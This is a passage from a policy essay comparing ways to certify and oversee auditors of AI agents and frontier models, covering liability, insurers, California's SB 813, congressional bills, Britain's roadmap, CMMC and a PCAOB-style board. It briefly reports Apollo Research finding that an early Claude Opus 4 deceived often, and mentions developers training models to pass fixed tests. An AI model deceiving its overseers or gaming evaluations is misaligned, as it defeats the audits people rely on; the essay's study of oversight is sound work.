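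Rotating auditors has the weakest record. Gujarat's old system already limited auditors to three years at the same plant, but they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, because the next auditor also wanted to be hired. In the supply-chain study, returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations, which supports changing the individuals on the team. Certifiers can do this at little cost. Replacing the whole firm is harder to justify while so few firms understand agents.

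Liability works by increasing what a careless certifier stands to lose. Suppose each of the 10 unfit agents has a 1% chance a year of causing $5 million of damage, and courts make the certifier pay a fifth of it. The expected cost is

10 × 0.01 × $5 million × 0.2 = $100,000 a year,

which cancels only half of the $200,000 gain. A small certifier might also go bankrupt before paying, and a large one can fight for years, as the women with PIP implants learned. Compulsory insurance would help with bankruptcy. Strict liability rules could also drive honest certifiers away from the riskiest agents, which need examination most, or lead them to write certificates so narrow that they promise nothing.

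An insurer that pays the certifier and will bear the losses itself wants to learn about an agent's faults before it sells a policy. Whether the insurer will bear those losses is the doubtful part of AIUC's argument for its own insurance. After a loss, the same insurer may prefer a finding that the vendor broke the policy's conditions, a kind of bias that the experiment with investor-paid ratings would lead us to expect. It would therefore be safer if the insurer left the vendor's certifier in place and paid a second laboratory for back-checks across all the agents it covers. This would need no change in the law, and the clients of a certifier that kept passing bad agents would soon pay higher premiums.

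## Auditors of frontier AI models and the proposals to license them

An insurer can pay a second laboratory to repeat the tests on the agents it insures, because the laboratory needs little more than access to each agent. Examining the underlying models is harder. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, come from a handful of companies, and outsiders can study unreleased versions only with the developer's permission. Many vendors build agents on the same few models, so a fault that a developer's auditors miss can affect the customers of all those vendors.

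### Who examines the models now

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people it works for. Commercial firms such as Irregular test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The British and American governments also have their own testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

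The developer decides what these evaluators may see and for how long. The terms are usually in private contracts, so outsiders learn them only if someone discloses them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about the training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. The government institutes are publicly funded, while commercial firms charge the developer and so have the usual conflict of interest of a certifier paid by its client.

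Outside evaluators cannot stop a model's release. In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic trained the model further and published the advice, but it was not obliged to do either, or to have Apollo test its models again.

As far as is publicly known, none of these organisations is accredited to test frontier models. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, would be the natural basis for accreditation, but it is hard to apply without an accepted test method. In Britain, UKAS has concentrated its AI work on the certification of management systems. Even CAISI had no statute of its own in June 2026, when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described a draft bill that would give it one. The evaluators' authority therefore depends on their expertise and on developers' willingness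 to invite them.

### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

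In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor may be under contract for a month before there are standards to audit against. It could spend that month learning how the company works. But if it helped write the standards, it would later be auditing its own advice.

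The accord copies much of the American system for auditing company accounts, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it leaves out the public body that inspects the auditors. The published commitments also set no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

### Assurance levels

The most detailed proposal for what such an audit should contain comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not assess their own work. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

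The institute's paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to non-public information. The audit should cover the whole organisation, including things a test of the public product would miss, such as how the developer protects its models from theft, how its managers make decisions about safety, and how its staff use unreleased models.

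The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's findings. At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, much as the best outside evaluators do today. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

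A level describes the audit, not the company. A developer could do well in an AAL-1 audit and badly in an AAL-2 audit because the second auditor saw more. Such a label would have been useful for the Grenfell cladding and the PIP implants, where readers of the certificates could not tell how much the certifier had taken on trust. But an auditor may exaggerate the level, so somebody still has to check the auditor. The higher levels also depend on techniques that are not yet ready and on access that developers may refuse. Without a legal requirement, the main pressure on developers would come from business customers and insurers that insist on an audit.

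### California's independent verification organisations

California has gone furthest towards licensing these auditors. Its governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and procedures, but the law sets no date for the first designation.

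Each applicant must describe its qualifications and propose its own tests and methods, so two IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different verdicts. The agency must consider whether the IVO has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result, which rules out only the most obvious form of bribery.

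The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of six kinds of problem:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list is sensible, but the law does not require the agency to watch audits or repeat any of the tests. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but may redact trade secrets and security information. The agency could add witness audits or back-checks when it writes the procedures, but otherwise it will learn about careless work mostly from complaints.

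No developer has to hire an IVO. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The clearest incentive to hire one arises in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

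Earlier versions of the bill went further. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury discussed whether certification might give developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a legal claim. A later version, according to a California Assembly summary, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Dropping the legal defence was probably an improvement, because the defence would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The loss of the commission is more regrettable, since nobody now has a duty to write a common test.

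On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A buyer may therefore encounter auditors registered in California, designated as IVOs, or accredited by a body such as ANAB. Only designation will mean that the state has found the auditor expert in assessing AI risks, and the state expressly declines to endorse any system an IVO has assessed.

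### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, but they differ on who would do the evaluating.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would grant or refuse a licence based on tests it had not run itself. A lenient verifier would do more damage under that system than in California, where a court can weigh the audit against other evidence.

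The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers deploy them, even internally. The discussion draft appeared about two weeks after the outline announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

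In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called a similar idea, truly independent monitors within AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions. The case for private verifiers is that they can adapt faster than the law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes them, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them would fail, and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would work if the verifiers were accountable for real outcomes. That condition is demanding. Competition among credit rating agencies did not stop large issuers from getting unduly favourable ratings.

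In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, a coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits, with the government setting the standards. Without such standards, an auditor has to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### Britain's case for waiting

The British government considered accreditation for AI assurance firms and decided that it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, and says that the quality of what they sell is unclear. It compares three remedies: supporting a profession whose members earn a personal qualification, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, or relying on UKAS to accredit the firms.

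The government argues against relying on accreditation now because assurance firms' services vary so much that requirements to fit them all would be hard to write, and because there are few standards for accredited firms to certify against. It also worries that certifying processes might suggest a consensus that does not exist and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, it took an average of six months to a year, by which time a frontier developer may have replaced its model.

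Britain therefore chose to build up the profession first. A consortium is to write a code of ethics, list the skills auditors need and work out what information they should be able to demand from clients. By June 2026 BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was leading this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. A separate £11 million fund will pay for new methods. A qualification for individual auditors would address the shortage of skills but do little about incentives, which were the real problem in Gujarat.

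The strongest worry about early accreditation is that it will preserve weak methods. Suppose an accreditation body approves a laboratory to run a fixed set of 500 hostile prompts. Buyers begin to ask for that test by name, other laboratories invest in it, and developers train their models to pass it. By the time researchers find a better test, the buyers, laboratories and developers all have a reason to keep the old one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a wider dilemma in which early action can entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

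The reply is that accreditation doesn't have to prescribe a fixed test. An assessor can already check whether an evaluator is independent of its clients, keeps proper records, employs qualified people and corrects its mistakes, and these checks don't become outdated when a new model appears. Accreditation bodies also grant some laboratories a "flexible scope", which lets them adopt new methods within a defined field without a fresh assessment each time. Developers are already hiring auditors, whether or not anyone has examined them, so delaying accreditation would leave unexamined firms using the same immature methods.

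This reply is convincing about the auditors' conduct but weaker on their results, because many readers will take an accreditation mark to mean that the test itself is reliable. An accreditation body that starts accrediting early should therefore state in the auditor's scope of accreditation which methods it has and has not validated.

### CMMC: a chain built from nothing

The American defence department has spent most of the decade building a certification chain of this kind. Contractors that handled sensitive defence information already had to meet 110 security requirements, but they assessed themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside companies assess many of the contractors.

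| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The department publishes the first version, with five levels |
| Mid-2021 | The first assessment companies receive authorisation |
| November 2021 | The department replaces the first version with a simpler one, with three levels |
| December 2024 | The final rule for the programme takes effect |
| January 2025 | Assessments for official certificates begin |
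| November 2025 | The department can start writing CMMC requirements into contracts |
| November 2026 | Planned start of the phase in which outside certificates become a normal condition for many contracts |

The first official assessments came almost five years after the first version, and the last step in the table came almost seven years after it. The security requirements had existed since 2015, and the department could recruit assessors from an established security industry. Most of the delay came from writing regulations and revising the design.

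A non-profit now called the Cyber AB approves the assessment companies. It began with volunteers and no government funding, and in September 2020 its website offered sponsorship packages for up to $500,000. Critics said companies in the programme could buy favour with the body that would oversee them. The non-profit withdrew the offer, and its chairman left.

To vet the programme's first assessors, the department used its own staff, who check the security of every company that wants to become one. The department also let the Cyber AB authorise assessors before the Cyber AB was ready to accredit them, on condition that it later meet ISO/IEC 17011 and pass peer evaluation. An AI programme could begin the same way, with a government institute testing the first auditors on a model whose faults it already knew.

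Numbers became the next problem. The department estimated that 76,598 contractors would need a certificate from an outside assessor, and there were about 80 assessment companies in late 2025. A certificate lasts three years, so once the programme is fully running each company would have to complete

76,598 / 3 / 80 ≈ 320 assessments a year,

or about six a week. The department is phasing in the requirement, and more assessors will join. Such a shortage changes the pressure on the assessors. With a queue of clients they don't need to be lenient to win business, but they earn more by hurrying.

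CMMC offers some support to both sides of the argument about starting early. The Defense Department had to abandon its first design, including 20 practices it had added to the original 110 requirements. But it kept those 110, so contractors that had worked on them lost little.

### Four designs compared

The proposals for frontier auditors follow four basic designs, which a government could combine. The times in the table are rough and assume that lawmakers or scheme owners have already agreed to go ahead.

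| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who can remove it | How soon it could start | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation through existing bodies | The developer | The accreditation body | About 18 months, as UKAS took for AI management systems, but only once a suitable standard exists | No accepted method to assess against |
| Government licence | The developer, from a state list | The licensing agency | In California, some time after the criteria are due in January 2028 | The agency may know less than the auditors it licenses |
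| Audit oversight board | The developer's board of directors | The oversight board | About two years | Needs a new law and a steady income |
| Government evaluators inside companies | The government | The government | 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act | Scarce staff and political pressure |

Under every design except government evaluators, the developer can also drop an auditor by not renewing its contract. This matters more for frontier models than elsewhere because auditors have so few potential clients. If the six companies in the White House accord were the whole market, an auditor that offended one of them would lose a sixth of its potential clients.

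The small number of clients also makes supervision much easier. An overseer that attended five of six frontier audits would have an 83% chance of being present at a lax one, and it could attend all six. Existing accreditation bodies are weak on expertise, however, because their assessors know how to examine an organisation but few could tell whether a test for deception was any good.

A licensing agency may have the same difficulty, and its advisers may have interests of their own. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. People also move between the two groups. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An agency can hardly avoid such people, but it can publish their interests and keep them out of decisions about particular auditors.

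The model for an oversight board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, pay for it. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It carried out limited inspections of the four biggest firms in 2003 and began regular ones in 2004.

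Unlike accreditation bodies, the board also publishes much of what it finds. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors have strong reasons to prepare for these inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and used them to improve the files for those audits. This kind of leak could not happen if an overseer attended every frontier audit, because there would be no list of selected audits.

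Government evaluators would not depend on developers for money. They could also use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm should have. The American nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at every working power plant and moves them after a few years so they don't grow too close to the operator. But the government would have to compete with developers for the same experts while paying much less. A minister who dislikes a company might also delay its model for reasons unrelated to safety, and nobody outside the government would be checking the evaluators' work. Publishing their methods and letting developers appeal to a court would reduce both risks.

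For frontier models, it would probably be best to have government evaluators test the most dangerous capabilities and an oversight board supervise the private firms that audit everything else. The board could start small, because it would have few audits to inspect, and developers could fund it through a compulsory levy. Neither arrangement would suit the much larger market for agents built on those models, where accreditation remains more practical because no government could station evaluators at thousands of vendors.
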